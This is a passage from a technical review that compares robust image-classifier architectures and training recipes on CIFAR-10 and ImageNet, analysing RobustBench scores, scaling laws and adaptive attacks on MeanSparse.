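| Network and dataset | Original score | Score when retrained | Ra network | Lead over retrained network | Lead over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
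| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 61.66% | 65.11% | +3.45 | +1.76 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.54% | 65.02% | 66.33% | +1.31 | +0.79 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 34.26% | 37.24% | +2.98 | +1.59 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 38.69% | 37.77% | 38.73% | +0.96 | +0.04 |

The shortfall of 1.69 points for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues trained that network five times, and the standard deviation was 0.12 points.

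The activation function is one possible cause. The networks of Wang and colleagues already used SiLU, whereas Peng and colleagues give ReLU as their default and mention no exception for the retrained networks. If the retrained networks did use ReLU, SiLU could account for up to 1.69 of the 3.45 points, leaving at least 1.76 for the changes to depth, width, stem and channel reweighting. The 3.45 points would still be a fair measure of the whole Ra design, which includes SiLU, but not of its improvement over the network Wang and colleagues published.

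Differences in the training program could also have lowered the score, since small details can change a score by more than a point. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 63.03% for a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on 20 million generated images, 1.24 points below what Wang and colleagues reported for the same amount of data, batch size and number of epochs. Wang and colleagues also list both 64.05% and 65.21% for WRN-28-10 with five million images and apparently the same settings, though the share of original images in each batch may have differed.

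If such a detail lowered all of Peng and colleagues' results, including those for the Ra networks, the retrained networks are the fairer comparison. If it lowered only the baseline results, the original scores are the better standard. The benefit of the Ra design for WRN-28-10 under this recipe could therefore be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.5 points.

Ra WRN-28-10 also needs almost twice as much computation per image as WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues doubled both the epochs and the batch size for the standard network, which raised its score to 63.96%. Ra WRN-28-10 still leads by 1.15 points when the two networks use about the same amount of training computation.

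The comparison with 50 million images uses a different kind of baseline. Peng and colleagues list WRN-70-16 at 93.25% on clean images and 70.69% under AutoAttack, the same scores that Wang and colleagues published. They almost certainly reused these scores instead of retraining the network, so this baseline did use SiLU.

Much of the apparent fall in the lead, from 1.31 points to 0.38, comes from the change of baseline. Against the published baseline score with one million images, Ra WRN-70-16 led by 0.79 points. With published baselines for both amounts of data, the lead therefore fell by 0.41 points instead of 0.93.

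With 50 million images, the Ra network was 1.39 points ahead under PGD-20, but most of that lead disappeared under the stronger AutoAttack.

### Why the leads shrink

With stronger training, the gain in points shrank by more than the baseline's smaller number of errors can explain. If having fewer errors to correct were the only cause, the percentage reduction in errors would have stayed roughly constant, but it fell. RobustResNet-A1 made 5.7% fewer errors than WRN-28-10 under basic TRADES, 4.4% fewer with CutMix, and 2.4% fewer with extra images. For WRN-34-R, the reduction fell from 3.4% under TRADES to 1.5% with extra images.

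Accuracy has risen further since the Ra network scored 71.07%. RobustBench lists a standard WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million generated images, at 73.71%.

Chance matters mainly for the smallest leads. If the standard deviation of 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues measured also holds for other networks, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. The 0.38-point lead of Ra WRN-70-16 is about twice that, but it amounts to only 38 of the 10,000 test images. The variation can be larger with basic TRADES, for which Shihua Huang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.29 points on WRN-28-10. The 0.31-point lead of Ra WRN-28-10 under TRADES could therefore easily be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why RobustResNet-A4's lead fell from 3.49 points to 1.03.

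The best evidence that the gains from extra data and from design overlap comes from WRN-34-R, because the same group trained both it and WRN-34-12 with and without extra images. WRN-34-R's lead fell by about two-thirds, from 1.63 points under TRADES to 0.60 with the extra images, and the results on overfitting suggest a reason. The Ra networks show less overlap. When standard adversarial training was replaced by training with a million generated images, their leads over the retrained baselines hardly changed for WRN-28-10, rose for WRN-34-12 and fell by a third for WRN-70-16. However, those baselines seem to have been weak with generated images, which may have hidden a larger decline.

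The measured gain may therefore be too large when a group retrains the baseline itself, because it has less reason to perfect a network it hopes to beat, and too small when the baseline is a published result whose designers tuned the training for that architecture. Under strong training recipes, the better new designs seem to lead by about one to two points, with a smaller lead for the largest networks, but the evidence is too mixed to support a precise figure.

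A cleaner comparison would train WRN-28-10 and RobustResNet-A1 with a million generated images, use SiLU in both, and tune the TRADES weight and weight decay separately for each. One 400-epoch training run takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for either network, four times as many as the basic recipe, so a group that could train more than 1,200 networks could repeat each run several times.

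## ImageNet results against later recipes and transformer-style networks

On CIFAR-10, the new designs often lost part of their lead when training improved. A similar test with better training is missing for ImageNet, where the published RobArch scores come from basic recipes. RobArch outperformed standard residual networks in a well-matched comparison. Later groups reached much higher scores, but they changed both the architecture and the recipe.

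### RobArch and ResNets under the same recipe

Peng and colleagues took their final ImageNet recipe from Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), who had published a ResNet-50 and a WRN-50-2 trained with standard adversarial training. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues added baselines for the two larger RobArch networks. All scores are under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Standard network | Parameters | Score | RobArch network | Parameters | Score | Gain |
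|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 34.96% | RobArch-S | 26M | 44.14% | +9.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 45M | 39.78% | RobArch-M | 46M | 46.26% | +6.48 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127M | 42.00% | RobArch-L | 104M | 48.94% | +6.94 |

RobArch-S even beats WRN-101-2, which has almost five times as many parameters.

Part of the gain comes from better classification overall. ResNet-50 labels 63.87% of clean images correctly and RobArch-S labels 70.17%. If the same share of correct predictions had survived the attack in both networks, RobArch-S would have scored

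$$70.17 \times \frac{34.96}{63.87} \approx 38.4\%$$

so about 3.5 of the 9.18 points go with higher clean accuracy, and the other 5.7 come from predictions that are harder to change.

The advantage also holds at other perturbation limits. Under 100-step PGD, RobArch-S led ResNet-50 by 7.91 points at 2/255, 8.81 at 4/255 and 5.94 at 8/255. The lead at 8/255 is the smallest in points but the largest in proportion, with RobArch-S scoring 21.77% against 15.83% for ResNet-50.

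Peng and colleagues ran PGD on the full ImageNet validation set but AutoAttack on only 5,000 of its images, the subset that RobustBench uses. For a score near 44%, the sampling error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{5000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

The difference in accuracy between two networks has a sampling error of up to about one point, probably less because both are tested on the same images. This error hardly matters for a gain of six to nine points, but it does matter for RobArch's lead over transformers.

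### The lead over XCiT

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw information from the others according to their content. XCiT is a variant that applies attention between channels instead of between patches. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained three XCiT networks in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, which were at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard when RobArch appeared. Peng and colleagues chose the sizes of RobArch-M and RobArch-L to match these networks.

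| Parameters | XCiT, clean | RobArch, clean | XCiT, AutoAttack | RobArch, AutoAttack | RobArch's lead under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26M | 72.34% | 70.17% | 41.78% | 44.14% | +2.36 |
| 46M | 74.04% | 71.88% | 45.24% | 46.26% | +1.02 |
| 104M | 73.76% | 73.44% | 47.60% | 48.94% | +1.34 |

Peng and colleagues copied the XCiT scores from the earlier work, so the networks differ in both architecture and training recipe. XCiT is also more accurate on clean images at every size. At 46 million parameters, its accuracy is 2.16 points higher on clean images and 1.02 points lower under attack, so the better network depends on how much a user values clean accuracy and robustness.

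Training settings alone can produce a trade-off of this size. Under Fast-AT, the lower perturbation limit reduced ResNet-50's robustness by about five points and raised its clean accuracy by 3.95 points. The XCiT comparison therefore shows that a convolutional network could match the best published transformers of 2022, but it is not good evidence that RobArch is the more robust architecture.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) had earlier come closer to a fair test of the two types in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. They gave ResNet-50 GELU, the activation function that transformers normally use, and compared it with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. The networks scored 35.51% and 35.50% respectively under AutoAttack, so neither type had a clear advantage at this size. Both scored far below the XCiT and RobArch networks.

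### One architecture, several recipes

The score of Swin-B, an 88-million-parameter transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image, varied widely with the training recipe. Peng and colleagues listed it at 38.61%, more than five points below RobArch-S, using a result from Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022). The following month, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported a Swin-B that scores 56.16%, which is 7.22 points above RobArch-L, although RobArch-L is larger than Swin-B.

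RobustBench lists several architectures more than once. The table uses a copy of its ImageNet results kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

| Architecture | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.24% (Wong and colleagues, 2020) | 34.96% (Salman and colleagues, 2020) | 8.72 |
| WRN-50-2 | 38.14% (Salman and colleagues, 2020) | 40.60% (a data-filtering method, 2024) | 2.46 |
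| Swin-B | 38.30% (Mo and colleagues, 2022) | 56.16% (Liu and colleagues, 2023) | 17.86 |
| Swin-L | 53.82% (a method based on input gradients, 2024) | 59.68% (MIMIR, 2023) | 5.86 |

For ResNet-50, switching from one-step training to the recipe of Salman and colleagues improved results almost as much as the whole RobArch-S design did. For Swin-B, the choice of recipe made about twice as much difference. These ranges depend on which recipes people submitted, so they do not show that transformers always respond more strongly to training.

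A poor training recipe can also make a good architecture look weak. After Fast-AT, ConvNeXt-T had a robust accuracy of only 10.51%, but its clean accuracy was just 21.35%, so it classified even clean images poorly. Swin-T had the same problem to a lesser degree, with 38.83% clean accuracy and 18.49% robust accuracy.

Peng and colleagues noted that networks of this kind usually train with very low learning rates and AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Fast-AT instead uses settings that suit ResNets. With a suitable recipe and a modified stem, ConvNeXt-T reached 49.46% under AutoAttack. RobArch-L scores lower, although it has over three times as many parameters.

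### ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem

That ConvNeXt-T comes from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They compared ConvNeXts with ordinary vision transformers (ViTs). Their main architectural change was to replace the patch stem, which both types of network normally use, with a short stack of overlapping convolutions. They also developed a training scheme that they describe as effective across architectures.

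The modified ConvNeXts perform much better than RobArch networks of similar size. The ConvNeXt parameter counts are for the standard versions, but the new stem changes these counts very little.

| RobArch network | Parameters | AutoAttack | ConvNeXt with new stem | Parameters | AutoAttack | ConvNeXt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S | 26M | 44.14% | ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 49.46% | +5.32 |
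| RobArch-M | 46M | 46.26% | ConvNeXt-S | 50M | 52.42% | +6.16 |
| RobArch-L | 104M | 48.94% | ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 56.14% | +7.20 |

Added capacity does not explain these leads. Before their stem was changed, the three ConvNeXts used about 4.5, 8.7 and 15.4 billion FLOPs per image, versus 6.2, 11.2 and 25.5 billion for the RobArch networks. The ConvNeXts are also 2.2 to 2.6 points more accurate on clean images, so they did not gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy.

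The leads still combine the effects of architecture and training, as RobArch's lead over XCiT did. Nobody appears to have trained a RobArch network with the scheme of Singh and colleagues, or a ConvNeXt with exactly the recipe of Salman and colleagues. Training a ConvNeXt that way would probably reveal little, because ConvNeXt-T did so badly with settings chosen for ResNets.

The stem result supports one of the RobArch design choices. Peng and colleagues found that ResNet-50 scored 1.40 points higher with a convolutional stem and later downsampling than with a stem that used separate 4×4 patches. Singh and colleagues, working independently with different networks and a different recipe, also favoured overlapping convolutions. Such agreement is rare among the design choices tested on ImageNet.

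Singh and colleagues found that their changes helped even more against types of attack not used in training. These attacks limit the sum of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the ℓ2 norm), instead of the largest single change. Peng and colleagues tested RobArch only against attacks that limit the largest change, so its robustness to the other two is unknown.

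However, the new stem is not essential for a high score. Liu and colleagues also trained ConvNeXts, which RobustBench lists without the modified stem.

| Architecture | Liu and colleagues, standard stem | Singh and colleagues, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 56.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 57.70% |

The version with the convolutional stem is 0.32 points ahead at the smaller size and 0.78 behind at the larger. Both differences are within the sampling error for 5,000 images. A strong recipe may make up for a weaker stem, much as TRADES reduced the benefit of the Ra design on CIFAR-10.

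### Design rules that ConvNeXt breaks

ConvNeXt has several features that Peng and colleagues advised against after their tests on ResNet-50. Its blocks are inverted bottlenecks with four times as many channels inside as outside. Each block has a single activation function, although removing activations had hurt ResNet-50. ConvNeXt also uses 7×7 kernels, which they found to be the least effective way to enlarge RobArch. Its last stage has as many blocks as its first, whereas RobArch-S has one block in the last stage and five in the first.

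ConvNeXt's high scores do not disprove the results of Peng and colleagues, who tested different designs. ConvNeXt's 7×7 convolutions are depthwise, so its inverted bottlenecks can keep a wider path between blocks than the ones they tested. ConvNeXt also uses a single GELU activation per block, while their test removed ReLUs.

The rules therefore describe which changes improve ResNet-50 under Fast-AT, given its other design choices, not which features a robust network must have. Testing one change at a time could not have led from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, because several of the necessary steps lower robustness on their own. Evaluating with Fast-AT would also have ruled out the finished ConvNeXt.

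### Differences between architectures within one group's results

Comparing networks from the same research group is more informative than comparing them across the leaderboard, because a group usually trains its networks in similar ways. Within a group, the differences between modern architectures are small.

| Group | Networks compared | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S | 49.46% and 48.08% | 1.38 |
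| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B | 56.14% and 54.66% | 1.48 |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B | 56.16% and 55.82% | 0.34 |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L | 59.56% and 58.48% | 1.08 |

ConvNeXt-T is also about 30% larger than ViT-S, which could account for some of its lead. The transformer trails in Singh and colleagues' results but leads in Liu and colleagues' results, so neither type is consistently more robust.

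The gain of RobArch-S over ResNet-50 is at least six times as large as any of these differences. This could be because the RobArch design is unusually good or because ResNet-50 is an unusually weak baseline. RegNet's large lead over ResNets under Fast-AT favours the second explanation.

### What a modern recipe might do for ResNet-50

All three adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the RobustBench table date from 2019 or 2020. The most useful missing result is a ResNet-50 trained with a strong modern recipe, which would show how much of RobArch-S's nine-point gain training alone can provide.

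The comparison by Peng and colleagues includes one higher score for ResNet-50, 40.93% with DiffPure, which they describe as a new method of adversarial training. But DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), is a purification method that adds noise to each test image, then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. The score therefore depends on a second, much larger model at test time and doesn't show what ResNet-50 can learn. RobustBench also excludes DiffPure because it has random components.

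The transformer results allow a rough guess. DeiT-S and ViT-S share the same basic architecture. It scored 35.50% in the work of Bai and colleagues and 48.08% with the training scheme and convolutional stem of Singh and colleagues, a gain of 12.58 points. ResNet-50 with GELU had matched DeiT-S almost exactly under the earlier training. It would need about 69% of the same improvement to catch up with RobArch-S:

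$$\frac{44.14 - 35.51}{12.58} \approx 0.69$$

ResNet-50 would probably gain less, because some of the 12.58 points come from the new stem, and ResNet-50 already has a convolutional one. Transformers also seem to depend more on the right recipe, as the failure of Swin-T under Fast-AT suggests. The only standard residual network in the table with a recent recipe is the WRN-50-2 trained with data filtering, which gained 2.46 points. That method was meant to make training more efficient, so a different recipe might add more.

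RobArch-S would probably improve with a better recipe as well, so catching up with its 2023 score would not make ResNet-50 equally good. The fair test needs four networks, with each architecture trained under both recipes. If R(a, t) is the robust accuracy of architecture a with recipe t, the change in RobArch's advantage is

$$\big[R(\text{RobArch},\text{new}) - R(\text{ResNet},\text{new})\big] - \big[R(\text{RobArch},\text{old}) - R(\text{ResNet},\text{old})\big]$$

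A value near zero would mean that the gains from design and training are additive, while one near −9 would mean that the new recipe had removed the benefit of the design.

The four results cover only two basic recipes. Moving from Fast-AT to standard adversarial training reduced RobArch-S's advantage under PGD by only 0.92 points, but the step from standard adversarial training to the recipes of 2023 is much larger. On CIFAR-10, where groups tested stronger recipes, the change in the lead ranged from almost nothing to a loss of more than two-thirds.

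*EasyRobust* points out that RobustBench lets users compare finished models but does not provide implementations of the methods that produced them. A group that wants to train an older architecture with a newer recipe therefore has to obtain or rebuild the training code first.

### The ImageNet leaderboard

RobArch-L topped the RobustBench ImageNet list in January 2023, 1.34 points ahead of the largest XCiT. On 28 February, Liu and colleagues published a study whose Swin-L raised the record by 10.62 points to 59.56%. When *Robust Principles* presented RobArch-L under the name Ra WRN-101-2 in August, the network was far below the best published result.

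The available copy of the RobustBench ImageNet list has 30 rows, including an ordinary ResNet-50 that scores 0.00%. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms dated the RobustBench repository's last update to 31 March 2025. The newest ImageNet entries are from September 2024, so the ranking does not cover later work.

| Rank | Network | Source | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
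| 2 | Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 8 | Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| 16 | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| 17 | Ra WRN-101-2 (RobArch-L) | Peng and colleagues | 73.44% | 48.94% |
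| 19 | XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 64.02% | 34.96% |

MIMIR uses masked image modelling, which hides parts of each image and trains the network to reconstruct them. It leads Liu and colleagues by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images, so the top two entries are effectively tied. With Swin-B, MIMIR scores 0.26 points lower than they do.

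Model size accounts for some of the 10.74-point gap between RobArch-L and the leading Swin-L. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) links the strong ImageNet results of this period to larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which each have almost 200 million parameters, nearly twice as many as RobArch-L. But the Swin-B of Liu and colleagues is smaller than RobArch-L and still outperforms it by 7.22 points, so size can explain at most about a third of the gap.

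All 16 entries above RobArch-L use transformers, ConvNeXts or both, and eight of them are single networks with fewer parameters than RobArch-L. RobArch-L is still the most robust network on the list that uses the ResNet block. The next most robust of these is the WRN-50-2 trained with data filtering, at 40.60%, although it has only two-thirds as many parameters.

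## The CIFAR-10 leaderboard since these families appeared

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 98 robust networks, none newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, counted the same number in July. Five of the entries use the new designs: two Ra networks, one RobustResNet and two versions of WRN-34-R. RobArch has no entry because Peng and colleagues built it for ImageNet.

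### Standings in 2026

RobustBench ranks networks by "best known robust accuracy", which is a network's lowest accuracy under any recorded attack. The table lists the top 14 entries except two ensembles, plus the WRN-34-R entries.

| Rank | Network | Added training images | Clean | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300M generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300M generated | 93.60% | 73.10% |
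| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300M generated | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Ra WRN-70-16 | 50M generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50M generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 7 | Ra WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 50M generated | 93.24% | 68.94% |
| 9 | WRN-28-10 | 20M generated | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| 10 | WRN-28-10 | 20M generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 11 | WRN-70-16 (2021) | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 12 | WRN-70-16 (2021) | 100M generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
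| 13 | WRN-70-16 (2020) | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 14 | RobustResNet-A4, listed as WideResNet-A4 | Photographs | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 24 | WRN-34-R with weight averaging | Photographs | 91.23% | 62.54% |
| 25 | WRN-34-R | Photographs | 90.56% | 61.56% |

Rank on the leaderboard depends more on training data than on network design. The WRN-28-10 in ninth place is almost two points ahead of RobustResNet-A4, with a quarter of the parameters and less than a seventh of the computation. It was trained on 20 million generated images, and images of that quality were not available when Shihua Huang and colleagues trained RobustResNet-A4. RobustBench mentions generated images in a note but does not count them as extra data, so its extra-data column does not separate networks trained with generated images from those trained without them.

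Among networks trained with extra photographs, RobustResNet-A4 ranks third, behind two WRN-70-16s, and WRN-34-R ranks lower. A standard WRN-34-10 from 2021 scored 62.83%, slightly more than the better WRN-34-R entry, with about two-thirds of the parameters and a third of the computation. Its training method was different, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the smaller last stage.

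Only the Ra entry has a close counterpart on the list, the WRN-70-16 just below it, which it leads by 0.38 points.

### How the scaling laws work

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the networks in first and third place for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a study of how robustness depends on network size and the number and quality of training images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when those statistics match.

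The group trained eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using each image about once. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With N as the number of parameters, D as the number of training images and q as the FID, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E(1+q)^{\epsilon}$$

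The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third is a floor that only better images can lower. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. WRN-70-16 performs about 145 multiply-and-add operations per parameter for each image, and a TRADES update takes about 27 forward passes. The group counted multiplications and additions separately, which doubles the total and gives a constant of 145 × 27 × 2 = 7,830.

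The formula shows why WRN-82-8 could beat a network more than three times its size. The first two rows below use the same amount of training computation, and all three use an assumed FID of 1.65, the best in the study.

| Network | Training images | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 100M | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 70.8% | 70.69% |
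| WRN-82-8 | about 340M | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 500M | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% | 73.71% |

WRN-70-16 had too few training images for its size. Moving the same computation from parameters to images raised the formula's parameter term less than it lowered the image term. The formula's predictions are slightly too low, given that PGD accuracy is usually about one point higher than AutoAttack accuracy. One possible reason is that these networks also trained on original CIFAR-10 images, while the networks used to fit the formula trained only on generated ones.

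Since α and β are almost equal, it is best to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. Even then, ten times the computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. WRN-94-16 needed roughly seven times the training computation of WRN-70-16 to gain three points.

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Debenedetti and colleagues also found diminishing returns, with extra computation helping adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published methods exactly, which is another reason to distrust small gaps between entries from different groups.

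### Why the top entry is a standard network

Bartoldson and colleagues knew that Peng and colleagues had raised the record with a modified network, but they kept the standard design because robustness researchers use it widely. They used the SiLU activation function in all their networks. They did not test a Ra network or a RobustResNet, so the top entry is not evidence against either.

Their formula offers a way to judge whether the Ra design was worth the extra computation. Ra WRN-70-16 needs 1.56 times as much computation per image as WRN-70-16. The formula predicts that using the same extra computation to train the standard network on 56% more images would gain about 0.8 points, twice the Ra network's lead. This estimate assumes the extra images are new, but both networks' training was already repeating images from a set of 50 million. It also applies only to this network size, and the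 smaller Ra networks had larger leads.

The constants could differ for another architecture. A better design might lower the size term or the floor, and lowering the floor would matter far more in the long run. Nobody appears to have fitted such a formula to any of the new families, so it is unknown whether their advantage would grow or disappear with more data.

### The limit near 90%

Even with an unlimited network and training set, the limit under the formula is about 84% at an FID of 1.65, rising to about 90% with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

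The 90% figure is uncertain. The group also fitted a second formula that treats image quality differently, and its floor for perfect images was 0.52 instead of 0.48. The same conversion gives an accuracy limit of about 87%. Both limits come from extending the fitted curves far beyond any network the group trained.

They also looked for a cause of the floor in the images. Under AutoAttack, WRN-94-16 misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that test, 727 images were invalid. In some of them, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In 39%, it had made the object look like another class,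 and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

If people would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the limit from the first formula. This agreement is weaker support for the limit than it seems. The attack targeted the network, so the test does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The people also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of their errors come from photographs that were already hard to label. The sample was also very small, with only three participants, all from one research team.

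Without the invalid images, WRN-94-16 scores 79.49% instead of 73.71%. The higher score is not comparable with the rest of the leaderboard, because the group looked for invalid images only among those that WRN-94-16 got wrong. This removed 727 of the network's errors and none of its correct answers. Another network would probably lose some correct answers if the same images were removed, so a fair comparison would need a set of valid images chosen without reference to any one network's results.

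### MeanSparse and adapted attacks

The highest AutoAttack score on the list is 75.28%, yet it belongs to the second-ranked entry. That entry uses MeanSparse, a method that changes a network after training. MeanSparse adds an operator at the activation functions. If a value x is close to its channel's average μ, the operator replaces it with the average:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \mu & |x-\mu| \le T \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

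The idea is that small deviations from the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. The operator also interferes with the test because its slope is zero wherever it outputs a constant, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal through that value.

An adapted attack can avoid this by running the network with the operator in place but using a smooth substitute for it when computing gradients. RobustBench combined this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, with the step-halving version of PGD from AutoAttack. The last row of the table comes from the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100.

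| Base network | Dataset | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adapted attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score by one to two points, but the adapted attack then brought it below the original network's score. The apparent gains therefore came from AutoAttack being the weaker test.

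The 68.94% robustness was measured on the Ra network with the operator added, so it does not establish how robust the unmodified network is. Without the operator, there are no flat steps to replace, and the adapted attack becomes the ordinary one, which AutoAttack already includes. The modified network may score 2.13 points lower because the operator damaged its robustness, or because the adapted attack found altered images that would also fool the unmodified network. Running the unmodified network on those images would settle the question, but RobustBench records no such test.

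Other entries suggest that AutoAttack is accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. For 11 of them, RobustBench also lists results from an additional attack that aims at several wrong classes, which lowered their scores by at most 0.13 points. If the Ra network behaves similarly, its score is reliable to within a fraction of a point, but even a correction that small would matter because its lead is only 0.38 points.

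AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of models with unusual components. One entry adds a neural ordinary differential equation, which treats the network's layers as a continuous process, to a published WRN-70-16. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the Ra network's score. The score fell to 64.20% when evaluators attacked the original WRN-70-16 and tested the entry on the altered images. Croce and colleagues invite such adapted attacks because designers may otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. Nothing in the WRN-34-R, RobustResNet or Ra designs blocks gradients as the added equation does, so there is no particular reason to suspect their scores.

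### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

The best CIFAR-10 result published since the leaderboard stopped changing comes from a transformer, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Juntao Wu, Ziyu Song and colleagues (2025). Older transformers did poorly on this dataset, and the best XCiT on the leaderboard scores 57.58%. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers with 2×2-pixel patches, using the same 50 million generated images as the Ra network and WRN-70-16.

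| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Ra WRN-70-16 | 267M | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After 2,000 epochs of training, ViT-B/2 is about as robust as the Ra network. Its 0.24-point lead could be due to chance, and the group chose the model's settings after comparing scores on the test images. But ViT-B/2 is more accurate on clean images and uses 21.9 billion FLOPs per image, just over a third of the Ra network's total.

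The largest result, ViT-L/2's 1.26-point lead over WRN-94-16, comes from a less even comparison. ViT-L/2 trained for the same number of epochs on fewer distinct images, but its size implies about 78 billion FLOPs per image, roughly 50% more than WRN-94-16. With that much extra computation, WRN-94-16 might have closed some of the gap.

Generated images greatly improved the transformers' robustness. In a shorter test under 40-step PGD, ViT-B/2 reached 56.85% when trained only on the original images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. Training the transformers with the usual optimiser failed, so the group switched to Lion, which updates weights using only the sign of a running average of gradients. The same switch raised WRN-28-10 by just 0.11 points, so the new optimiser does not explain the transformers' advantage over wide networks.

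Juntao Wu and colleagues took the Ra network's small gain as a sign that further changes to wide residual networks would bring little. That gain is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of very large networks, and Ra WRN-28-10 gained at least 1.76 points from the same kind of redesign. A better reason to move on from wide residual networks is their finding that an almost unmodified transformer matched the redesigned network with much less compute.

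### Later use of the designs

Work from 2026 mostly still uses standard networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a new defence on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automatic robustness testing, uses ten leaderboard networks and treats the WRN-70-16 with 70.69% as the state of the art, although three unmodified single networks on the April list score higher. MeanSparse (2024) is the clearest case of later work built on a Ra network, but it used the network as a strong starting point, not to study its design.

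Convenience probably explains much of this. Researchers testing a new training method need earlier scores for the same architecture to compare against, and 22 of the 98 entries on the CIFAR-10 list use WRN-34-10, while only one uses RobustResNet-A4. The lack of reference results also affects *VanillaBench*, which compares each robust network with an ordinarily trained version of the same architecture but has to use the closest standard design for the Ra networks.

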